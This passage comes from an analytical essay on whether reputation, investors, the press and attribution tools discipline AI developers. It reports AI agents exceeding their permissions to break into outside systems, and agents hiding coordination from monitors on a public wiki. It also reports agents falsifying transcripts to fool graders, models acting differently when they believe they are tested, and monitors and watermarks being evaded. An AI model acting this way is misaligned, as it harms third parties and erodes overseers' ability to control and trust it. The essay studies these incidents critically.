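Le Jeune and colleagues also looked at whether companies changed their chatbots after a failure. They started with more than 700 reported incidents, selected 68 harmful conversations that they could document, and classified the damage to the company that had deployed the chatbot. Harm to reputation was the main damage in almost 90% of incidents. But they counted bad press coverage as harm to reputation whether or not any customer left, and they could only collect failures that had become public. (They also work for Giskard, which sells tests for AI systems.) The company changed nothing about the system in 69% of incidents, issued a fix in 19%, and shut the system down in 12%.

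One of the fastest corrections came from OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users and praise plainly bad ideas. Screenshots spread within hours, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other tests looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

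The failure was visible, everyone knew whose chatbot it was, and it annoyed the company's own users, so all the conditions for a reputational penalty were present. Yet there is no sign that OpenAI lost business. By its own count, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August. Growth might have been faster without the episode, and the quick withdrawal may be why few people left. The case shows fairly clearly that the remedy was easy, since OpenAI had the previous version ready and needed only to switch back. Fear for its reputation was enough to make OpenAI do that, but had not made it heed its testers a few days earlier.

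In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that the chatbot Grok would undress real people in photographs on request. Elon Musk's company xAI owned both Grok and X. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, which then spread on X. X first put the responsibility on its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026).

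On January 9 X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On January 14, a little over two weeks after the flood of images began, it announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The correction was incomplete. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok.

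On January 6, while the images were still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had probably agreed to the terms before the scandal broke, so the deal doesn't prove that they were indifferent to it, but the scandal didn't stop them either. The more serious threat came from governments. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation in January and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A European Union ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026.

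A plausible reason for the difference between the two cases is who was complaining. Many of ChatGPT's users disliked the flattery once they noticed it, and they could leave. Many of Grok's users wanted the images. The victims were the people in the photographs, who might never have opened Grok and had no subscription to cancel. The same contrast exists between a company that sells bad apple juice, which harms its customers, and one that pollutes a river, which harms other people. The two AI companies also differ in other ways, and removing a whole category of images is harder than restoring an earlier version of a model.

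### Harms that have not happened yet

The market already punishes companies whose AI fails paying customers, especially when it is inaccurate. It punishes harm to third parties much less reliably, and usually only with outside pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues list several companies that changed course after an incident. Besides Cruise's recall, they cite Meta, which closed Facebook's face-recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap, which added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. In each case the pressure came from regulators, courts or the press, not from anything the companies had told their investors.

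None of these studies covers catastrophic risk. If a developer made a disaster slightly more likely last year but no disaster happened, the databases don't record it and no share price fell as a result.

Investors could react to a danger before it materialises by demanding a higher return from companies exposed to it. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested whether they do, using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the news into categories from a standard list of AI risks, measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected news in each category, and checked whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns.

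Misinformation was the only category that passed the test reliably. Shares that moved most with this news earned about half a percentage point a month more than those that moved least, after allowing for other known influences on returns. Shen suggests that investors were responding to uncertainty about AI policy, because coverage peaked around events like the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. The result is therefore probably not about false information as such. The category for unsafe AI systems, which includes severe system-level failures, could not be tested because the recurring topics in the news yielded no usable measure of it.

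A higher required return would in any case penalize every company whose shares react to bad news about AI, whether or not it had been careful. Shen notes that investors can protect themselves against trouble at a single firm by spreading their money, and so have no reason to demand extra return for it. If investors did begin to demand a higher return for the risk of an AI disaster, a developer that ran every safety test could face much the same increase as one that ran none.

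## Can outsiders see dangerous AI behaviour before it does great damage?

Customers and investors cannot punish a developer for running a high risk of disaster unless they can tell it apart from a careful one. For rare disasters, the most obvious evidence, whether one has happened yet, is almost useless.

Suppose a developer is either careless, with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, or careful, with a 0.1% chance. An observer has no idea which and starts at even odds. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. A careful developer has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years like this, but a careless one has about a 90% chance. The observer's confidence that the developer is careful therefore rises from 50% to only

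0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

Reaching 90% confidence would take about 243 years without an incident. If the observer instead knows that one of two developers is careless and the other careful, ten years without an incident at either would provide no evidence of which is which.

A clean record is far more informative when careless companies fail often. If a careless company's chatbot has a 50% chance of embarrassing it each month and a careful company's has a 5% chance, six clean months make the observer 98% confident that the company is careful.

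Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, might help outsiders judge developers when disasters are rare. Suppose near misses are 30 times as common as catastrophes, so that a careless developer has a 30% chance of one each year and a careful developer 3%. Ten years without a near miss would make the observer 96% confident that the developer is careful. But this assumes that outsiders hear about every near miss. If they hear about only one in ten, the observer's confidence falls to 57%.

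### What outsiders can look at

Editors compile the public databases of AI incidents largely from press reports. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely report their own incidents, so these databases depend heavily on journalists and other outsiders to notice them.

Incident counts also depend on where the editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27, political influence campaigns for 25, and AI agents and cybersecurity for only 11. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites and running code.) Atherton warns against treating these numbers as measures of how often harms occur. Many of the new entries came from Kosovo because fake election videos there had prompted a search through older local news.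 Others concerned events from years earlier, such as Google's failure to send urgent warnings of an earthquake in Turkey in February 2023. Comparing developers by their number of entries would therefore partly measure the editors' research interests.

Developers also publish test results, usually in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. They choose most of the tests themselves, and outsiders learn very little about models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release. Customers had never used this model, so they could not have noticed anything odd about it.

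Outside investigators can see more, but only if the company lets them in. After the break-in, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers had a few days in OpenAI's offices and that their review covered roughly the week of the break-in. The review did not cover a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that groups like METR have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later gave METR eight weeks to investigate incidents at Anthropic, with an option to extend, and allowed employees to share confidential information. Those terms are much better, but they still required Anthropic's agreement.

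### The German wiki

Evidence of dangerous behaviour can also be public for months without outsiders recognising it. On May 24, 2026, AI agents from OpenAI began posting on DSEWiki, a publicly editable website for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used the wiki to share answers to timed exercises in looking up information online. They also exchanged advice on getting around their restrictions and hiding from human monitors.

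In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) describes what happened next. A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and began deleting them. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, and on June 19, having noticed the deletions, they began backing up their pages. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco appeared on the site, browsing as a person would. The editing stopped on June 22, apart from a last flurry on July 1 and 2. By then the agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEWiki and about 1,000 more on other sites.

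OpenAI did not tell the public. After it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, two members of Congress asked whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says OpenAI refused to answer. Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the break-in. Some of these people also described resistance to a wider investigation, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. The company has not said when it learned of the posts. If the visitors on June 21 were its employees, as the timing suggests, someone at OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before the public did.

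The public found out because four researchers, working as the Nightingale Collective, went looking after the Hugging Face break-in made them wonder whether other agents had left traces online. They asked an AI model what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, checked the candidates, and rebuilt the deleted pages from DSEWiki's edit history. They published their findings on September 4, the same day as the Reuters report. Volunteers soon found more sites, and by September 9 Fortune (2026) was reporting 12.

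On September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question to cover in publications. It promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

The incident databases did not help find any of this. Atherton's summary of entries added to the AI Incident Database from May to July does not include the wiki, although the agents were posting there during those months. The database's entry on the wiki, *Incident 1668*, cites the researchers' report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another public monitor, which has an entry dated September 4. Its AI-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), gives the starting date as May 2023, three years too early.

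The posts themselves did little damage, but they were a public sign that OpenAI's agents were working together to get around restrictions, about seven weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The moderator saw them and, understandably, treated them as spam. The people best placed to recognise what the posts meant worked at OpenAI. Outsiders understood them only after a more serious incident gave them a reason to search, which was too late to warn anyone about the break-in.

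### What developers found in their own logs

OpenAI, at least, seems to have known about the wiki while the agents were using it. Developers have since discovered other incidents that nobody inside or outside the company noticed at the time.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the logs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access, and it broke into a real organisation's systems. In one incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside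 computers. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models had done in testing and training. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity. As The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, almost no other developer could carry out a search on this scale, and even Anthropic did not find the January incident until August.

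Anthropic's understanding of the incidents changed too. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, as the models appeared to have mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that their targets were real, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its first account would have been too reassured.

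OpenAI learned of some incidents from other organisations. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular, a testing contractor, told the company on July 29 that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website during an exercise. On August 3, the UK's AI Security Institute told the company about two unauthorised actions by another model. Meanwhile, OpenAI was searching its own logs month by month, working backwards from the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by September 25 the company had notified dozens of third parties and identified 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images on image-hosting sites.

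OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26 (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). It had about 50 petabytes of data to examine and expected the work to take months (Prokerala, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

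Sometimes one part of a company sees a danger that another part misses. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how significant this was, and the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in resumed a few days later.

These searches show that a firm has an option besides safety and secrecy. It cannot conceal an incident it doesn't know about, but it can avoid looking for one. If no outsider has noticed anything, a search costs money and may turn up incidents, so a firm that cares only about its reputation has a reason to leave its logs unread. Anthropic searched anyway and published what it found within a week. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic may have expected awkward questions, and it would presumably have looked worse if someone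 else had found the incidents first. One company's scandal can therefore make harms at another company more visible.

Searching logs can also make a careful company look less safe than a careless one if observers judge safety by the number of known incidents. Anthropic now has four known intrusions from these tests, while a developer that never searched its logs might have none.

### The press as an informal regulator

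The Nightingale researchers and Reuters did some of the work of a safety inspector when they exposed the wiki posts. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to test whether news coverage could keep AI developers acting safely without government regulation.

In the model, each developer makes either a safe product or an unsafe one, and the safe one costs more to make. Users cannot tell them apart. A user gains 0.4 by adopting a safe product, loses 0.8 by adopting an unsafe one, and gets nothing by refusing. Before deciding, the user can pay 0.1 to follow a news outlet that investigates developers and judges them correctly 90% of the time. A free outlet is also available, but it does not investigate and is right only half the time. Users and developers gradually switch to whichever strategies earn more.

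With these payoffs, good journalism is worth paying for only if between about 41% and about 82% of developers are already safe. Below that range, users do best to refuse every product, and above it, they do best to adopt everything without checking. Within the range, reliable news brings safe developers more customers.

The result is often a cycle. Reliable coverage makes unsafe products unprofitable, so more developers become safe. Users then stop paying for coverage because they no longer seem to need it, and unsafe developers return to exploit them. The model can also settle permanently into a state where every developer is unsafe and every user refuses to adopt. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them ended this way.

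Expensive investigation makes it much harder to keep developers making safe products. If following the reliable outlet costs 0.2 instead of 0.1, paying for it is worthwhile only when between about 64% and 68% of developers are safe. The simulations also showed that as investigation became more expensive, the press had to be more accurate to keep developers safe, and beyond a certain cost developers always chose to make unsafe products.

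The wiki investigation was probably cheap by the standards of AI safety, since the evidence was on public pages and an AI helped the researchers decide where to look. Investigating the January intrusion would have required Anthropic's private logs, which no newspaper could have bought. The model also leaves out the fact that other news outlets can repeat a story for free, so the outlet that paid for the investigation may recover little of the cost.

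Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model only harms to a product's users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. A user who reads the warning can avoid the harm by refusing the product. The wiki's moderator could not avoid harm this way, and ChatGPT's customers had little selfish reason to leave over harm to the moderator, as with other harms to third parties.

### Can tests reveal the danger first?

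If tests could measure a model's dangerous tendencies, outsiders would not need to wait for incidents. A tester can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times, which avoids much of the problem with clean records. Anthropic later recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Ten runs are usually enough to tell an 80% tendency from a 30% one, whereas the observer at the start of this section needed 243 years.

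Outside testers can also notice trouble quickly. On July 25, the UK's AI Security Institute began the tests that led to its incident. It noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. But it found the problem by monitoring the network, not from the models' test scores.

But Anthropic built its simulation after it knew what had gone wrong. Its tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe, partly because none had mixed signs of reality and simulation in an exercise with no permitted solution. METR (2026) had already questioned how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were when it reviewed the company's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems the month before, but Anthropic did not find out until August.

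Another difficulty is that models may behave differently when they believe they are being tested. The two newer Claude models took harmful actions in the simulation only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so they might behave better when the stakes are real. But Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when it was attacking real systems, and it often continued even when researchers reran the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real.

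Developers try to find the reasoning behind such behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts. This is useful but fallible. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, wrongly classing it as harmless on the basis of the model's written reasoning. The method may also be getting less effective. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it was releasing in September 2026, it found that the chain of thought could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, complained to the company in a letter that the new model was harder to audit.

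A clean test record does not rule out very rare dangerous behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, it has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests without failing. Once it is handling a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about ten times a day. Testers can catch such behaviour by concentrating on the situations most likely to provoke it, but they have to think of those situations first.

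Tests are still much better evidence than an uneventful history, especially for comparing models in situations someone has anticipated. But they cannot yet show whether a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%. Customers and investors can respond only to published results, and there may be none for a model that is used only inside the company.

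## Can a harm be traced to the firm whose AI caused it?

A published test result includes the model's name, but most harms have to be traced to their source. This is easy if a chatbot insults a customer, because the company's name is on the screen. But after a break-in or a fraud, someone has to work out whether an AI system was involved, which model it was, which firm built or ran it, and which of that firm's decisions caused the harm.

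To judge a firm by a harm its AI caused, people need to know which firm it was and what it decided. If they learn only that "an AI" broke into a company, the whole industry shares the loss of trust, as with the unlabelled goods in Klein and Leffler's model. Knowing the name of the AI model helps if it identifies a firm that is responsible for it. Customers who know the firm but not what it did cannot tell whether it was careless or unlucky, a difference that mattered to investors after plane crashes.

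Investigators do not have to settle these points in order. A server's name in a log can identify the firm before anyone knows which model the server was running. But any of the four steps can fail, and an investigation with an 80% chance of success at each would trace the harm to the firm's decision only about 41% of the time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Within days, Hugging Face worked out that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. Both companies have since published detailed accounts.

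The intrusion began on July 9, and for the first two days the agents worked from other people's machines. They entered Hugging Face's own systems on July 11, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains, and Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, according to a summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

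Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent system that took many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived virtual machines. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and shown no interest in anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agents. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The company reported the crime to the authorities without knowing who the attacker was.

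The next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected any of its data. OpenAI's technical report dates this query to July 17, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research servers, but nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility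 on July 21.

### If OpenAI had not looked, or had not spoken

Luck played a large part in tracing the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert, and OpenAI says those attacks played no part in the break-in. If the agents had stopped on July 13, they would not have triggered that alert, and OpenAI might have continued to think it was only a customer of Hugging Face.

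Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives a slightly different account, based on unnamed sources, in which employees spotted clues in OpenAI's logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. Reuters could not establish what had made them look. OpenAI complained of several inaccuracies in the story but did not say what they were. If Hugging Face's announcement prompted the search, the victim's decision to go public mattered as much as OpenAI's alarm.

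If OpenAI had never looked, Hugging Face would still have had the server name. That was a strong but ambiguous lead, since an intruder might have broken into OpenAI as well or planted the name to mislead. Proving the connection would have required OpenAI's own records. Hugging Face had already called the FBI, according to Reuters, and investigators can ask a court for records that a company won't hand over. So Hugging Face or the FBI would probably have traced the break-in to OpenAI eventually, though perhaps months later.

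It is harder to imagine OpenAI finding out and saying nothing. OpenAI learned the truth in the same exchange that it gave Hugging Face the means to work it out, and after that a cover-up would have needed Hugging Face's cooperation. OpenAI could have stayed silent only by not asking for the credentials to be revoked, and at that point it had no reason to think the request would incriminate it. The next company in this position will know that such a request can. In the German wiki case, by contrast, the agents' posts did little damage, nobody with detailed logs was investigating, and OpenAI kept quiet for weeks.

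Tracing the attack also depended on the victim's skill. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* casts doubt on whether OpenAI would otherwise have identified the attack. That doubt may be too strong, given the alert on July 19, but a small business with no AI specialists could hardly have done the same analysis.

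Even then, Hugging Face depended on OpenAI to learn which models had attacked it. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model that had carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the research model's techniques on another server and copied some private data. Customers have reason to care which model did what, because GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of the two they could stop buying.

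### Logs, accounts and chat records

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can record each request, the account that sent it, and what the model did in response. No other evidence covers as many of these steps. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes how the company caught a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic, which believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group, banned the accounts and notified the victims. Its records linked the intruder to Claude, while the victims' own records might have shown only that there was an intruder.

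Such logs are useless if nobody reads them, and they can also be wrong. After the break-in, outside researchers invited by OpenAI studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents involved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they saw was minor, and the agents were trying to fool an automated marking system, not investigators. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

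A simpler weakness of account records is that they identify an account's owner, not whoever is using it. OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and shared them with one another. Anyone relying only on Hugging Face's account records would have suspected those users.

Police and courts can obtain chat records from a suspect's devices or from the developer. On January 1, 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. The truck, which he had loaded with fireworks and fuel, exploded and injured seven people. Six days later, Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack and showed reporters his questions about explosives. Police could not have learned this from the wreckage, but the chat records identified the user, the chatbot and the company.

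They did not settle whether ChatGPT had made any difference. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had supplied only information already available online and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. If so, the soldier could have found the same information with a search engine, and it is hard to name a decision by OpenAI that would have prevented the explosion.

Chat records can help trace a harm to a firm only if somebody has kept them. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. Courts can override such policies, as a federal court in New York did in May 2025 when it ordered OpenAI, in a copyright case, to keep chats it would otherwise have erased. But an order cannot recover chats that have already been erased. Investigators also won't think to ask for records unless they suspect that a chatbot was involved. What they find may stay confidential until a trial,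 and until then it does little to help customers decide which firm to trust.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and identifiers

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer hides in a model's output and can later detect with a secret key. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) sets out one well-known method. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software nudges the model towards green words. If the lists are of equal size, about half the words in ordinary text will be green by chance. The detector counts the green words, G, among the total, T, and calculates how surprising the count is:

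z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 words are green, z is about 5.7. Chance would produce a count that high less than once in 100 million texts, so it would be strong evidence of which developer's system wrote the text. But if 14 of 20 words are green, the same proportion, chance would produce at least as many about once in every 17 texts. Rewriting also weakens the mark. If someone replaces half of the 200 words at random, the expected number of green words falls to about 120, which chance would match or exceed roughly once in 350 texts. A developer that used 120 as its threshold when checking millions of documents would get thousands of false alarms.

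Investigators also need some of the model's output to check for a watermark. Deepfakes and fake news articles reach them, but advice that a criminal reads and acts on does not.

Fingerprinting identifies a model by how it answers questions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) identified 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. The method can reveal which model an application is running even if its owner doesn't want to disclose it. However, it only works while the application can still be queried. Hugging Face no longer had an application to query by the time it wanted to know what had attacked it.

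Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a secret answer to a secret question, so they can recognise copies later. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten recent schemes against an opponent trying to hide that its model is a copy. The researchers defeated all ten while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints of this kind may catch a careless company that breaks a licence, but probably not a competent attacker. Neither kind shows who was operating the model.

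Identifiers for AI agents are meant to fill that gap. Proposals such as "Know Your Agent" would give each agent a registered identity, somewhat as banks must verify their customers. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that a reputation cannot sensibly attach to such an identity. An agent is an assembly of a model, instructions, permissions to use tools, and stored memory, and its owner can replace any of these while keeping the name. A good record earned with the old parts is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with new ones. The owner can also copy or discard an agent with almost no effort or expense, and the agent doesn't suffer when people stop trusting it. The paper recommends constraining and monitoring agents while they work instead of rating them afterwards.

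The argument is persuasive about agents, but it is weaker against an identifier that leads to a firm. The firm keeps its name when it changes an agent's instructions, and it does suffer when customers leave. The objection about easily replaced identities still applies, though, if a firm can register its agents through a shell company and close that company after a scandal.

Identifiers also work only for agents that carry them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's accounts, and the names they gave themselves on their private message board confused even investigators who had OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, but it was the name of two agents.

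### When no single company holds the evidence

The Hugging Face case was easy to trace in one respect, because OpenAI had built the models, was running them, and kept the logs. With a downloadable model, one party can build it while another runs it and holds any logs. Hugging Face liked GLM-5.2 partly because it could run the model on its own machines and keep all data about the attack under its control. A criminal who downloads the same model gets the same privacy, and its developer, Z.ai, would have no record of what the criminal asked and no account to close.

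An investigator who identified the model would know who developed it but not who used it. Someone else may have retrained the model to remove its safeguards, and a hosting company may have rented out the computers. Watermarks are little help here, because users can alter the model that is supposed to produce them. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods don't reliably survive common changes such as further training or merging one model with another. Reputation should therefore deter a developer that runs its own models more than one that gives them away, even if the models given away do more harm.

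A criminal can also divide a job among several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had a strong model with good safeguards do the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and a weaker, less guarded model do the rest. One such pair produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while neither model alone managed more than 3%. The strong model's developer would see only harmless requests in its logs. Something similar happened on a small scale at Hugging Face, where an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential it had found on the agents' message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. OpenAI is responsible for both models, so there was no dispute over which company was at fault, as there would have been between two rival companies.

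More often, a deployer stands between the developer and the victim. A bank that builds an assistant on someone else's model writes the instructions, chooses the tools and decides what the assistant may do without asking. Any of these choices, or the model itself, can cause a failure, and each company holds only its own part of the records. Customers know the bank's name, so they will tend to blame the bank. That supports Tsoy's assumption that a developer loses little directly from such failures. The bank can complain to the developer or switch to another, but it first has to work out that the model caused the failure, and it may prefer not to discuss the failure in public.

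When someone deliberately misuses a model, the public can blame that person instead of the developer. The developer can point out that the user lied to the chatbot or could have found the information elsewhere, and often this will be true. Showing that the model made a difference requires comparing what the attacker achieved with what they would have achieved without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

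In the worst cases, investigators may never suspect that AI was involved. If a terrorist used a model to plan a biological attack, doctors could identify the disease and scientists might learn something about how it was made, but nothing in the pathogen would show who or what had given advice. If the model ran on a laptop that the terrorist then destroyed, there might be no evidence left. Cyberattacks leave more traces. Hugging Face recognised an AI partly from the sheer number and pattern of its actions. But an experienced human hacker who consulted a model about one difficult step would leave no such pattern. For these harms, the attribution factor in the inequality could be close to zero, however many people died.

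### Blaming the wrong firm

The attack on Hugging Face could have been blamed on the wrong party. The agents launched it from an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an investigator who traced the attack back only one step would have found that customer. Modal's technology chief confirmed to Axios that the customer was also a victim (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). On July 30 Hugging Face also had to correct its published account to make clear that the makers of ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running, had played no part in how OpenAI ran it.

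Some of the evidence was misleading. The agents had scattered code from the test across Hugging Face's servers, and the company could not tell it apart from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. As a result, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to an article for SANS, a security training organisation, by Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem on the incident.

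Other people mislead on purpose about which firm is responsible. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a program that posed as an official OpenAI project and stole passwords from the developers who ran it. Watermarks can also be forged. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) shows how to imitate the watermarks of leading schemes for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. A propagandist could use the technique to make a rival's model appear to have written a forgery.

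An honest test can also point to the wrong firm if the suspect was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a fingerprint test gives a match for 95% of texts from a certain model and wrongly matches 5% of texts from others. If that model wrote one in 50 of the texts under investigation, the chance that a match is correct is

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 28%

Mistakes of this kind weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. Imagine that a careful developer turns a criminal away, the criminal uses a rival's model instead, and the public blames the careful developer anyway with probability f. The precaution has then lowered the developer's chance of blame from a to f, not from a to zero, so the test from the first section becomes

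d × v × (a − f) × δ^T × L > c

The precaution in the earlier example cost $50 million, cut the probability of harm by ten percentage points and protected $1 billion of reputation. If the harm is certain to become visible, the penalty is immediate and a is 0.9, the precaution is worth $90 million to a firm that is never falsely blamed (f = 0). It is worth $60 million if f is 0.3 and $40 million if f is 0.5. At $40 million it is worth less than it costs, so the firm would do better to skip it.

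Wrong guesses about whose AI was responsible could do worse damage than that. Schneier on Security predicts that the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would cause an international crisis. For four days after its announcement, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that a Chinese company's model was responsible.

### From a name to a judgement of carelessness

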